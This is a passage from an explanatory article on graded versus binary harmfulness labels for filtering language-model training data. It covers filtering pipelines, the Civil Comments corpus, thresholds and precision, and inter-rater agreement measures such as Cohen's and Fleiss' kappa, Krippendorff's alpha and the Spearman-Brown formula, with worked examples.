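# Graded and Binary Harmfulness Labels for Filtering Training Data: Reliability and Thresholds

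## What harmfulness labels are and how they filter training data

Training data curation is the selection and cleaning of the text from which a large language model learns. Most of that text comes from the web, and some of it contains insults, threats, sexual material or instructions for doing serious damage. Many developers try to remove such documents before pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This requires judging each document, and a harmfulness label records that judgement. A binary label marks a document as harmful or not harmful, while a graded label rates it on a scale that is either continuous or has more than two ordered levels.

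Whether the labels are graded or binary, the filter must either keep or remove each document, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the filter removes documents. Thresholds often fall among crude or sarcastic texts, and people agree far less about whether these are harmful than they do about a death threat or a recipe.

Scoring text is one of several ways to filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight filtering strategies. Some developers use only sources they trust, such as Wikipedia. Others delete text that contains a word from a blocklist, or exclude whole websites by address. Another strategy uses toxicity classifiers, which are models that score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. Stranisci and Hardmeier criticize recent reports for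 describing their filters in very generic terms. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filters for not-safe-for-work content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

### Following one document through the filter

*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) openly describes the whole pipeline used to build a Hindi corpus for LilMoo, a small language model. The pipeline takes pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and first applies simple rules to remove those that come from banned addresses, aren't in Hindi, contain garbled or repetitive text, or nearly duplicate other pages.

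Fatimah and colleagues then draw a random sample of 320,000 documents and give it to an LLM grader, a large language model prompted to label or score texts for harmfulness. Their grader, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rates toxicity on a five-level scale. Human raters can do the same job. Grading the whole corpus this way would cost too much, so the team uses the grades to train a much smaller classifier that can score every document. In this classifier, an existing Hindi encoder turns each document into a list of numbers, and a small added layer learns to predict the grade from them.

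Our page now has a toxicity score, which is a small model's estimate of the grade a larger model would have given it. Probably no person or large model ever graded the page itself, because the sample covered fewer than one document in 200.

The last step is to apply a threshold. Fatimah and colleagues remove documents that score above 3, which on whole-number levels means 4 or more. This removes 498,892 of 83,580,399 documents, about 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the text, because toxic documents tend to be longer. The team keeps the removed documents in a separate set for research on toxicity.

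In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme for Portuguese, with 700,000 documents graded by an LLM. They set 2.9 million documents aside and kept 372 million. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) screens for dangerous biological knowledge instead of abuse. It first checks every document against a list of keywords such as "pathogen", which takes little compute, and sends those with two or more hits to a classifier. It then excludes from training the documents whose probability of unsafe content exceeds a preset threshold.

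A classifier trained on binary labels still needs a threshold for filtering because it outputs a graded score. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a multilingual model, trains binary toxicity classifiers, ranks each language's documents by score, and removes the top 5%, so the cut-off score can differ between languages. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for data used in later training stages, uses two thresholds. Its example settings keep texts that score below 0.1 and remove those above 0.5, and an LLM grader can review the texts in between.

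### The Civil Comments corpus

Civil Comments is a public corpus of about two million news comments, and its labels preserve much of the disagreement among the people who labelled them. The comments come from a plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The plug-in's makers released the archive when they shut down. Jigsaw, the Google sister organisation behind the comment-scoring service Perspective API, then had crowd workers label the comments.

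Each worker rated the toxicity of a comment without seeing the comment it replied to. *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a notebook.community course page that copies Jigsaw's data description, lists the four possible answers. "Very toxic" means a "very hateful, aggressive, or disrespectful" comment that is very likely to make the reader leave the discussion. "Toxic" means a rude or unreasonable comment that is "somewhat likely" to do so. The other two answers, "hard to say" and "not toxic", are not defined.

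VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most comments had three to ten raters, drawn from a pool of almost 9,000 people, but a few had thousands. Yue (2026) reports in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that 66% of comments had four raters.

The vote share is the fraction of raters who answered "toxic" or "very toxic", and a comment counts as toxic when that fraction is at least one half. With four raters, the vote share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so one changed vote moves it by 0.25. A binary label set by comparing the vote share with a stated threshold is a majority label, although "majority" is slightly loose here because a two-two tie also counts as toxic.

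The count treats "very toxic" and "toxic" alike. It also treats "hard to say" like "not toxic", as *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) states, so a comment that all four raters marked "hard to say" gets the same 0 as one they all marked "not toxic". Two votes of "very toxic" and two of "hard to say" give 0.5, as do two votes of "toxic" and two of "not toxic".

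In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) convert the continuous toxicity scores in Civil Comments to binary labels at a threshold of 0.5, as many studies do, and train a classifier on those labels. Nobody asked the raters a yes-or-no question about toxicity. The labels are binary only because of the threshold, and anyone who has the vote shares can choose a different one.

### Four things a graded number can mean

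A "toxicity score" can express how bad a text is, how many people object to it, the probability a model assigns to it being harmful, or how sure one person is that it is harmful. For example, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of Civil Comments in which "haha you guys are a bunch of losers." has a score of 0.893617. That is 42 divided by 47, so it looks as though 47 people rated the comment and 42 of them called it toxic or very toxic.

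This comment has a high vote share because nearly everyone agrees that it is a bit rude, but its severity is low. A severity rating grades how harmful a text is, and on a scale from 0 to 1 that includes threats and calls to violence, this comment belongs near the bottom, at perhaps 0.2. A coded slur, by contrast, may do real harm but get few votes because most raters do not recognise it. Jigsaw made severity a separate target in a later competition, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, which asked for models that rank comments "from innocuous to outrageous".

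A classifier score is the number, usually from 0 to 1, that a trained model gives a text. Developers often read it as a probability, but the training labels determine what it is the probability of. VentureBeat describes models that learn from vote shares. In its example, if 7 of 10 people call a comment toxic, the model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. A good model of that kind would give the "losers" comment about 0.89. A good model that learned from majority labels would give it nearly 1, because the comment clearly belongs to the toxic class. A mediocre model might give it 0.6, only because "haha" and "you guys" appear mostly in friendly comments.

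A rater's own uncertainty is a separate matter. A rater can be quite sure that the comment is a mild insult, or can wonder whether the writer was teasing friends. Raters in Civil Comments could express such doubt only by answering "hard to say". Five of the 47 apparently did not vote toxic, and it is unclear from the vote share whether they disagreed with the others or were unsure.

| Graded number | Value for the "losers" comment | What 0.5 means |
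|---|---|---|
| Severity | About 0.2 (illustrative) | Halfway up a scale whose steps its designer chose |
| Vote share | 0.89 | Raters split evenly, possibly over something trivial |
| Model's probability | 0.6 to nearly 1, depending on the model and its training labels | The model cannot separate the classes here, though people might agree completely |
| One rater's confidence that it is toxic | Not on record | One person cannot decide, perhaps for want of context |

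A filter that removes everything at 0.5 or above would keep this comment if the number is a severity rating and remove it if the number is a vote share. If the number is one rater's confidence, the filter would discard texts because the rater was unsure, when asking another rater seems more sensible. "Intermediate case" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a text with a mid-range severity rating, vote share or classifier score, and a text may be intermediate on one of these and extreme on another.

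### Errors, prevalence and precision

A false positive is a harmless text that the filter removes, and a false negative is a harmful text that it leaves in. Dhara and Sheth note that in a comment section, false positives risk suppressing legitimate expression and false negatives let abuse continue. In training data, a false positive removes something the model could have learned from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scored web documents for safety and treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. It lists safety data sheets and source code among the typical false positives.

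Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that are harmful under a stated definition, so it depends on both the collection and the definition. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), Jigsaw's paper on Civil Comments, reports a prevalence of 8.00% among 1,804,875 comments, but 28.38% among those that refer to homosexual people. Raising the cutoff for counting a comment as harmful from one half to three quarters of the votes would lower both figures.

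Precision is the share of removed texts that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harmful texts are. Suppose that 1% of a million documents are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly removing 2% of the rest. It removes 9,000 harmful documents and 19,800 harmless ones, a precision of 31%. A fixed removal quota, like the 5% in *Apertus*, also limits precision. If only 1% of a language's documents were toxic, removing 5% of them would give a precision of at most 20%, even with a perfect ranking.

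Developers can estimate a filter's precision by checking a sample of the documents it flagged, but they cannot use that sample to estimate how many harmful documents it missed. In the audit for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2.7% of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe turned out to be severe. All the audited documents had scores of 3 or more, so the audit did not measure false negatives below that score. Low precision matters less in this project than in most, because the developers attach written reflections to the documents they flag, and a false positive only adds a reflection to benign text.

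### Reliability and validity

These error terms all treat some reference label as the truth. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements assume reliable labels, an assumption they call significant and that does not hold in every use. Reliability is whether a label would repeat if the same rater saw the text again next month or if four different raters had been assigned it. Validity is whether the label captures the harm the developer cares about.

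Labels can stay almost the same when the grading is repeated and still measure the wrong thing. Yue describes an LLM grader, Claude Haiku 5.5, that gives nearly the same labels on a second run but tends to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. It labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Human labels can also miss harm. The Civil Comments raters judged whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion. A polite, well-organised guide to culturing a dangerous pathogen would drive nobody out, so different panels could consistently label it "not toxic", and a filter that relied on those labels would leave it in the training data.

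Poor reliability also undermines validity. If a new panel of four raters would change a comment's score from 0.5 to 0.25, its majority label depends more on who rated it than on the comment, and a classifier trained on many such labels partly learns random variation among raters. Reliability is easier to check than validity. It takes only a second set of labels and a count of how often the two sets agree, whereas to settle validity a developer has to argue about which harms matter for a particular model.

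## How to measure agreement between human raters

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, or observed agreement (Pₒ), which is the share of documents to which two raters give the same label. Two raters who differ on 40 of 1,000 documents have a Pₒ of 0.96. Pₒ is easy to understand, but it can be high even when raters label at random. If two raters each independently flag a random 5% of the documents as harmful without reading any, on average both will flag 0.25% of the documents and both will pass 90.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

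Most of the other agreement measures correct for chance. They give the raters' agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement above chance. They differ mainly in how they define chance agreement and in whether they count a small difference between two ratings as a full disagreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who have labelled the same documents:

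κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding the products. For the random flaggers above, Pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Their Pₒ is the same, so their kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

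### The prevalence effect

Kappa depends heavily on how common the harmful label is. In each of the two collections below, the raters disagree on 40 of 1,000 documents.

| | Mostly safe collection | Balanced collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 30 | 480 |
| Raters disagree (20 each way) | 40 | 40 |
| Both raters say safe | 930 | 480 |
| Observed agreement Pₒ | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Expected agreement Pₑ | 0.905 | 0.50 |
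| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |

In the mostly safe collection, each rater flags 50 documents, so the raters would agree on 90.5% of documents by chance. They actually agree on 96%, which is 5.5 of the 9.5 percentage points possible above chance, or 0.58. In the balanced collection, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 96% agreement is 46 of the 50 possible points, or 0.92.

The lower figure reflects a difference that matters for a filter, even though the raters made the same number of mistakes in both collections. When one rater flags a document in the mostly safe collection, the other agrees 60% of the time (30 of 50), compared with 96% in the balanced collection. A filter removes only flagged documents, so the 930 easy agreements about safe text are little evidence of whether it removes the right ones.

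Kappa depends on how common harmful documents are in the sample, so comparing kappas from different collections can mislead. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful documents, wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. Their kappa is 0.78 if half the sample is harmful, but the same raters get 0.27 if 1% is harmful. Researchers often enrich their samples with harmful text because a random sample of the web would contain very little. A kappa from an enriched sample will usually be higher than the same raters would achieve on the text the filter will process. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites a review of 591 language datasets in which many papers reported kappa-type figures without accounting for class imbalance.

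Kappa falls in the same way when most items are labelled harmful. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as mental-health counsellors and used an LLM to rate the severity of harm in each conversation from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, two human experts independently labelled 100 conversations as harmful or not, and the study counted LLM scores of 2 or more as harmful. The LLM agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of conversations, but kappa was only 0.327.

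The published rates fit a table of 91 conversations in which the LLM and the first expert agreed that 75 were harmful and 4 were not, and disagreed on 12. The LLM therefore agreed on four of the nine conversations the expert considered harmless. Chance alone would give 80% agreement on such a table. Agreement with the second expert was lower, at 80.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.387, because that expert considered 23 of 90 conversations harmless, which lowers chance agreement to 67%.

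Lee and colleagues describe these results as strong alignment. That is fair for harmful conversations, since the LLM caught more than 90% of those that either expert called harmful, but too generous for harmless ones, where the evidence is limited and not encouraging. The team also excluded conversations that an expert rated neutral, nine or ten per expert. This probably raised the agreement, because one would expect more disagreement between the LLM and the expert on doubtful conversations.

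### Panels of three or more raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels that apply binary labels or unordered categories. It first measures agreement within each document, as the share of rater pairs that match:

Agreement on one document = Σ m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of raters, m is the number who chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. With four raters, a unanimous document scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.5, and a two-two split scores 0.33. Pₒ is the average score over all documents. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the votes. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every document.

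Kappa can be very low for hateful text. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, had three crowd workers label each of several thousand tweets, about 14% of which were hateful. Raw agreement was 72%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.16. The workers also answered sub-questions about derogatory language and its target, and their final verdicts matched their earlier answers 94.5% of the time, so they were not obviously careless. Much of the disagreement probably came from different ideas of what counts as hate.

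Rahman and colleagues warn that kappa is not comparable across studies, and also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less sensitive to prevalence. On their data, Fleiss' kappa is 0.16 and AC1 is 0.58. The two differ only in how they define chance agreement, Pₑ. The reported figures imply that about 21% of individual votes were for "hateful", which makes Pₑ 67% under Fleiss' kappa. For binary labels, AC1 sets Pₑ at 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of harmful votes, which gives 33%.

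A reasonable argument for AC1 is that raters do not guess on every document, so kappa may subtract far too much for chance agreement. But AC1 has a drawback for anyone building a filter. It is higher for the mostly safe collection above (0.96) than for the balanced one (0.92), even though the raters confirm each other's flags far less often in the mostly safe collection. Kappa seems the better choice here, as long as it is reported with the prevalence and the table of counts.

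### Near misses on a graded scale

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa treat all disagreements equally. This suits yes-or-no judgements but discards information from graded ones, where ratings of 4 and 5 are a smaller disagreement than ratings of 0 and 5. The table below shows invented severity ratings of six documents by two raters, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Document | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
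| Rater 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The raters match on three documents and miss by one level on the other three. Percentage agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.40.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It assigns each pair of ratings a penalty, which is zero for a match, and compares the penalties that occurred with those expected by chance:

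Weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average expected penalty)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two ratings, so a two-level disagreement has twice the penalty of a one-level disagreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance, so it is four times as large. For the six documents, the average observed penalty is 0.5 with both weightings. The expected penalty is 2.0 with linear weights and 6.17 with quadratic weights, which gives kappas of 0.75 and 0.92. Without weights, the same twelve ratings give a kappa of 0.40. Because kappa depends so much on the weights, readers need to know which ones a paper used to interpret its "weighted kappa".

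Krippendorff's alpha takes the same approach and works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement within documents. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled and reassigned at random. Both depend on a distance function that suits the label. Nominal distance, for unordered categories, is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Interval distance, for numerical ratings, is the squared difference between two ratings.

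Nominal alpha for the six documents is 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. The two ratings differ on three of the six documents, so Dₒ is 0.5. The twelve ratings pooled for Dₑ are three 0s, three 1s, one 2, one 3, three 4s and one 5. They form 66 possible pairs, of which 9 match (three pairs each of 0s, 1s and 4s) and 57 differ. Dₑ is therefore 57 / 66, or 0.864, and alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 0.864 = 0.42.

For interval alpha, the squared differences within the documents are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which again average 0.5. Over the 66 pooled pairs, the squared differences add up to 443 and average 6.71. Alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 6.71 = 0.93. It is high because interval distance takes the size of each disagreement into account, and the raters' disagreements are tiny compared with the spread of ratings across documents.

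If rater 2 had given document F a 0 instead of a 4, nominal alpha would barely change, from 0.42 to 0.41, because the raters already disagreed on F. Interval alpha would fall from 0.93 to 0.32, because F would contribute 25 of the 27 points of squared difference. A developer would want to know about this disagreement, since one rater considered F the worst text in the sample and the other found nothing wrong with it.

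*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a larger example with four observers and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha handles missing ratings by comparing only the ratings each item has, and it excludes items with a single rating. For these data, alpha is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal distance and 0.849 with interval distance. Ordinal distance uses only the order of the levels and how often raters used them. It is the safer choice for most severity scales, because interval distance assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and few scale designers have shown that. A team should choose the distance before seeing the results, because otherwise it can report whichever one gives the highest alpha.

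The matching of measures to labels below largely follows James.

| Measure | Raters | Kind of label | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two at a time | Binary or unordered categories | Looks high when one label is rare |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Binary or unordered categories | Varies with prevalence |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered levels | Depends on the weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, equally many per document | Binary or unordered categories | Varies with prevalence |
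| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, gaps allowed | Any kind, with a suitable distance | Depends on the distance |

James also states that nominal alpha equals Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything. For the six documents, the two are only roughly equal, at 0.42 and 0.40 respectively. Alpha pools both raters' labels before calculating chance agreement and adjusts for small samples, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's label frequencies separately.

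### The reliability of an average

All the coefficients so far describe single ratings, but a classifier often learns from the average of several. An average is more reliable than its parts, because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If one rating has reliability R₁, the mean of k ratings has reliability

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

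With R₁ = 0.68, an alpha that researchers have reported for toxicity ratings, the formula gives a reliability of 2.04 / 2.36, or about 0.86, for the mean of three ratings and 10.2 / 10.52, or about 0.97, for the mean of fifteen. Reliability rises because averaging reduces rater error. If the total variance of single ratings is 100 units, a reliability of 0.68 means that 68 units come from differences between documents and 32 from rater error. Averaging three ratings with independent errors cuts the error variance to a third, about 10.7 units, so the reliability is 68 / 78.7, or about 0.86. With fifteen raters, the error variance falls to about 2.1 units.

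Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the prediction on a dataset of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity in meaning. They collected 13 ratings per pair in each of two separate rounds of crowd work. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and the means of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940. The formula's predictions followed the measured agreement at every number of ratings in between, although they were based on only two ratings per pair. Word similarity is less contentious than hate speech, so this result supports the formula more than it supports any particular figure for harm.

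Differences in panel size can also obscure which raters are more reliable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports the reliability of coherence ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The crowd's average rating is more reliable than the experts' (0.83 against 0.79), but a single expert is more reliable than a single crowd worker (0.56 against 0.49). With only three crowd workers, the reliability of the average would fall to about 0.74. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater and average figures, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that people use.

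The main assumption, that raters' errors are independent, is doubtful for harmful text. Raters from one country may all miss the same coded slur, and because they agree, the statistics count their shared mistake as a real difference between documents. If 10 of the 68 units in the example were shared error, the mean of fifteen ratings would still have a reliability of 0.97, but real differences in harm would make up only about 83% of its variance. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove the shared error. Panel members who train together or see each other's answers also share errors that a new panel would not, so the formula overstates how closely a new panel would reproduce their average.

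The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable and that error is equally large on every document, and it needs a suitable agreement coefficient as its starting figure. Interval alpha is suitable because it comes from a model that splits each rating into a document effect and random error, according to the documentation of the R package *krippendorffsalpha*. Quadratic weighted kappa is also suitable, according to Wong and Paritosh, but nominal alpha, which is meant for unordered categories, is not.

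Finally, the formula applies only to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. To measure the reliability of its majority labels, a team can have two separate panels label the same sample and compute kappa between the two panels' majority labels.

### The customary cut-offs

Researchers usually judge whether a coefficient is high enough by one of two conventions. Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis proposes that researchers may rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, may draw tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and should discard anything lower. In a 1977 article, the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch used kappa to classify agreement as slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80), or almost perfect (above 0.80).

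Landis and Koch based their bands on personal opinion and offered no evidence for them. Krippendorff's cutoffs are also customary, and his approach sets the minimum according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. The conventions also contradict each other. A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale and acceptable in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which requires at least 0.6, but under Krippendorff's rule the researcher would discard the data.

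Real datasets often have alphas near these thresholds. In *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021) report alphas of 0.67 for English comments, 0.76 for Tamil and 0.54 for comments that mix the two languages. The English figure is rounded, so we can't tell whether it reaches 0.667. The mixed comments, which are the largest of the three sets, fall below it. However, Chakravarthi and colleagues had the raters discuss their disagreements and discarded comments they still could not agree on, so the final labels may well be better than an alpha for the separate judgements would suggest.

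Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about which band a kappa belongs in. For the first expert in *MHSafeEval*, a rough standard error for kappa is √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / N) / (1 − Pₑ), or about 0.18 with 91 conversations. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.03 to 0.68, or from worse than chance to "substantial". James advises researchers to report such intervals. Averaging ratings can also change the band. The word-similarity ratings count as moderate when taken singly and as almost perfect when averaged in groups of thirteen. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether averages should have their own cut-offs.

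Even a coefficient well above every cut-off cannot justify a particular filtering threshold, because it summarizes agreement over the whole range of ratings, while agreement at a threshold depends on the documents rated near it. The six documents had an interval alpha of 0.93. When their ratings are converted to binary labels, nominal alpha is 0.59 if the filter removes everything rated 1 or more, 1.0 at a threshold of 2, 0.69 at 3, 1.0 at 4, and 0 at 5. Six documents are far too few for real use and exaggerate these swings, but alpha can also vary with the threshold in a large sample.

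The spread of the sample matters for the same reason. Raters can easily tell recipes from death threats, so a sample made up of both yields a high coefficient. In the variance example, 68 units came from differences between documents and 32 from error. If a developer kept only documents of middling harmfulness, and the variance between documents fell to 17 units, reliability would drop from 0.68 to 0.35 even though the raters made no more error than before. A developer who plans to set a threshold among such documents needs to measure agreement on them.

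The choice of threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is, which none of these formulas take into account. Suppose two developers use the same severity ratings, one to screen for insults and the other to screen for instructions on culturing pathogens. The first might sensibly remove documents rated 4 or more, while the second removes those rated 2 or more.

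## Asking raters a yes-or-no question or using a graded scale

The two developers in the last example can choose different thresholds because they have severity ratings. If raters had only said whether each document was harmful, both developers would have to accept whatever threshold the raters had in mind or pay for new labels. But a graded scale requires finer judgments from raters, who may agree less about six levels than about two. The most direct evidence comes from studies with both kinds of label for the same texts.

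### Both formats on the same texts

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 internet users 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. For each tweet, participants said whether it was hate speech (yes or no), whether Twitter should ban it (yes or no), and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own opinion.

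Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups, so the six-point scale did little or nothing to improve agreement. The comparison has two weaknesses. Participants gave the graded answer last, after committing to two yes-or-no answers. The tweets also came from hashtags that people can use as insults, so the sample probably had few obviously harmless texts, which raise agreement.

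The averages were far more reliable than the single answers. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares correlated at 0.895. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts about the same correlation. It applies here because nominal and interval alpha are identical for answers coded 0 and 1. A single-answer reliability of 0.23 gives 0.88 for the mean of 25 answers and 0.90 for the mean of 31, and two such means should correlate at about 0.89. The share of yes votes is therefore a fairly reliable graded score if enough people answer, even though each answer is unreliable. Ross and colleagues suggest treating hatefulness as a matter of degree, but their data support collecting many answers more than they support the six-point scale.

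Researchers can also collect graded labels and merge the levels afterwards. Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) did this with the seven REACT datasets in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*. Speakers of each language collected positive, neutral and hateful sentences about a particular group of people, and a second speaker relabelled some or all of them. The table shows agreement on the three classes, and on two classes after the team merged "positive" and "neutral" into "non-hateful".

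| Dataset | Kappa, three classes | Kappa, two classes | Alpha, three classes | Alpha, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, Black people | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Afrikaans, LGBTQ | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian, Russians | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Ukrainian, Russian speakers | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Russian, LGBTQ | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Russian, war victims | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
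| Korean, women | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Merging raises kappa in six of the seven datasets, but alpha in only four. Kappa rises sharply in the dataset on Russian speakers in Ukraine because most of the disagreement was about whether a harmless sentence was positive or neutral, which makes no difference to a filter. The dataset has equal numbers of positive, neutral and hateful sentences, so chance agreement on three classes is one third, and the kappa of 0.47 before the merge means that the two labels differed for about 35% of the 1,200 sentences. After the merge, they differed for only about 6%.

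In the Korean dataset, by contrast, alpha fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when three levels were reduced to two. The three-class alphas are too far above the kappas to be nominal, so they were probably calculated with partial credit for near misses. A sentence that one person calls neutral and another calls hateful is a near miss on the three-level scale but a complete disagreement when there are only two levels.

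These figures show the effect of merging labels, not of changing the question, because nobody asked the REACT raters a yes-or-no question. One of the two labels is the category a collector was trying to fill, so the sentences are probably clearer than randomly chosen text.

*DravidianCodeMix* (Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues, 2021) reports alpha for the same labels with two distance functions. For offensive language in YouTube comments, nominal and ordinal alpha are 0.745 and 0.763 in Tamil, 0.835 and 0.837 in Malayalam, and 0.846 and 0.844 in Kannada. The labels record whether a comment is offensive and whether it targets an individual, a group or something else. These categories have no order, since an insult to a group is not one step worse than an insult to a person. The ordinal figures therefore depend on an arbitrary ranking. We can't infer from the small differences that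 order hardly matters for ratings of harm, or predict how a severity scale would perform.

### Why a binary and an ordinal coefficient are not comparable

A binary coefficient is usually lower than an ordinal one even when the raters are equally good. Suppose two raters place every document on a continuous scale of harm, their ratings follow the same normal distribution, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.68. Interval alpha is then also 0.68. Now suppose that each rater says "harmful" for every document above the median. For a cut at the median, kappa has a simple formula:

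κ = (2 / π) × arcsin(ρ)

With ρ = 0.68 and the cut at the median, the raters agree on 74% of documents and kappa is 0.48. The raters perceive the documents just as before, but two documents on either side of the median now get opposite labels, however close together they are. Kappa falls as the cut moves away from the median, to 0.39 if 10% of documents lie above the cut and 0.24 if 1% do.

A team that reports a kappa of 0.48 for yes-or-no labels may have raters just as consistent as a team that reports an alpha of 0.68 for severity ratings. To compare the formats fairly, a researcher can convert the graded ratings to yes or no at the severity level that matches the yes-or-no question, then compute the same binary coefficient for both. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who answer a yes-or-no question may use a different threshold.

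### Why published agreement varies so much

Agreement coefficients for harmful text range from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, which Rahman and colleagues found for hateful tweets, to 0.93 for the Russian LGBTQ sentences in REACT. Prevalence explains only part of this range.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, had three trained raters label 3,000 chatbot responses as unsafe or not. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.83. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, so chance agreement is almost the same as in the tweet study, which also used three raters and binary labels. The two kappas are therefore comparable, and the difference between 0.16 in the tweet study and 0.83 here must come from the texts, the raters and the instructions.

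The texts were probably the most important of these. Vidgen and colleagues wrote 100 blatantly dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, and chatbots mostly either refuse such requests or help with them. Rahman and colleagues selected tweets that at least one of their classifiers had scored as likely to be hateful, which brought in many doubtful cases.

#### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

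Guidelines for raters come in two main types. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply the developer's rules even where they disagree with them, so a disagreement between raters means that a rater made a mistake or that the rules are unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own opinions, and a disagreement may only show that their opinions differ. Vidgen and colleagues used prescriptive guidelines and revised them over several rounds to settle edge cases.

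In the German study, seeing Twitter's definition evidently changed people's opinions but did not consistently improve their agreement. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, against 17.6% in the other group, and their answers on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Six raters from the research team, who knew the usual definitions well, had reached an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. Even detailed rules may not produce good agreement, since Rahman and colleagues' crowd workers had definitions and sub-questions and still agreed poorly.

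A developer who filters against a written policy needs prescriptive labels. Higher agreement among raters then suggests that the policy is clear, but not that it is right. Descriptive labels suit a developer who wants to know how many readers would object to a text. If the instructions mix the two, nobody can tell whether a split vote reflects a vague rule or a real difference of opinion.

#### Sampling and the number of classes

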